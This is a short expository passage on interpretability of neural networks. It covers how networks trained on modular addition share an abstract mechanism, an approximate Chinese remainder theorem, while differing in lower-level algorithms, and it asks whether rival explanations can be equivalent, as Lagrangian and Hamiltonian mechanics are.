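Some questions about mechanism have different answers at different levels of description. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) describes two algorithms for modular addition, in which numbers wrap round as hours do on a clock. Both place the numbers on a circle, but one multiplies the two inputs' coordinates, while the other averages them and takes absolute values. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) finds that networks of both kinds carry out the same more abstract algorithm, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. The networks therefore share a mechanism at the more abstract level but differ at the lower one, where only one of the algorithms multiplies the inputs' coordinates.

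Méloux and colleagues raise the possibility that some rival explanations are like the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but make identical predictions. The choice of coordinates for a transformer's residual stream may be an example. But that choice does not affect which inputs produce equivalent states, or whether disabling a particular attention head affects all those states alike.
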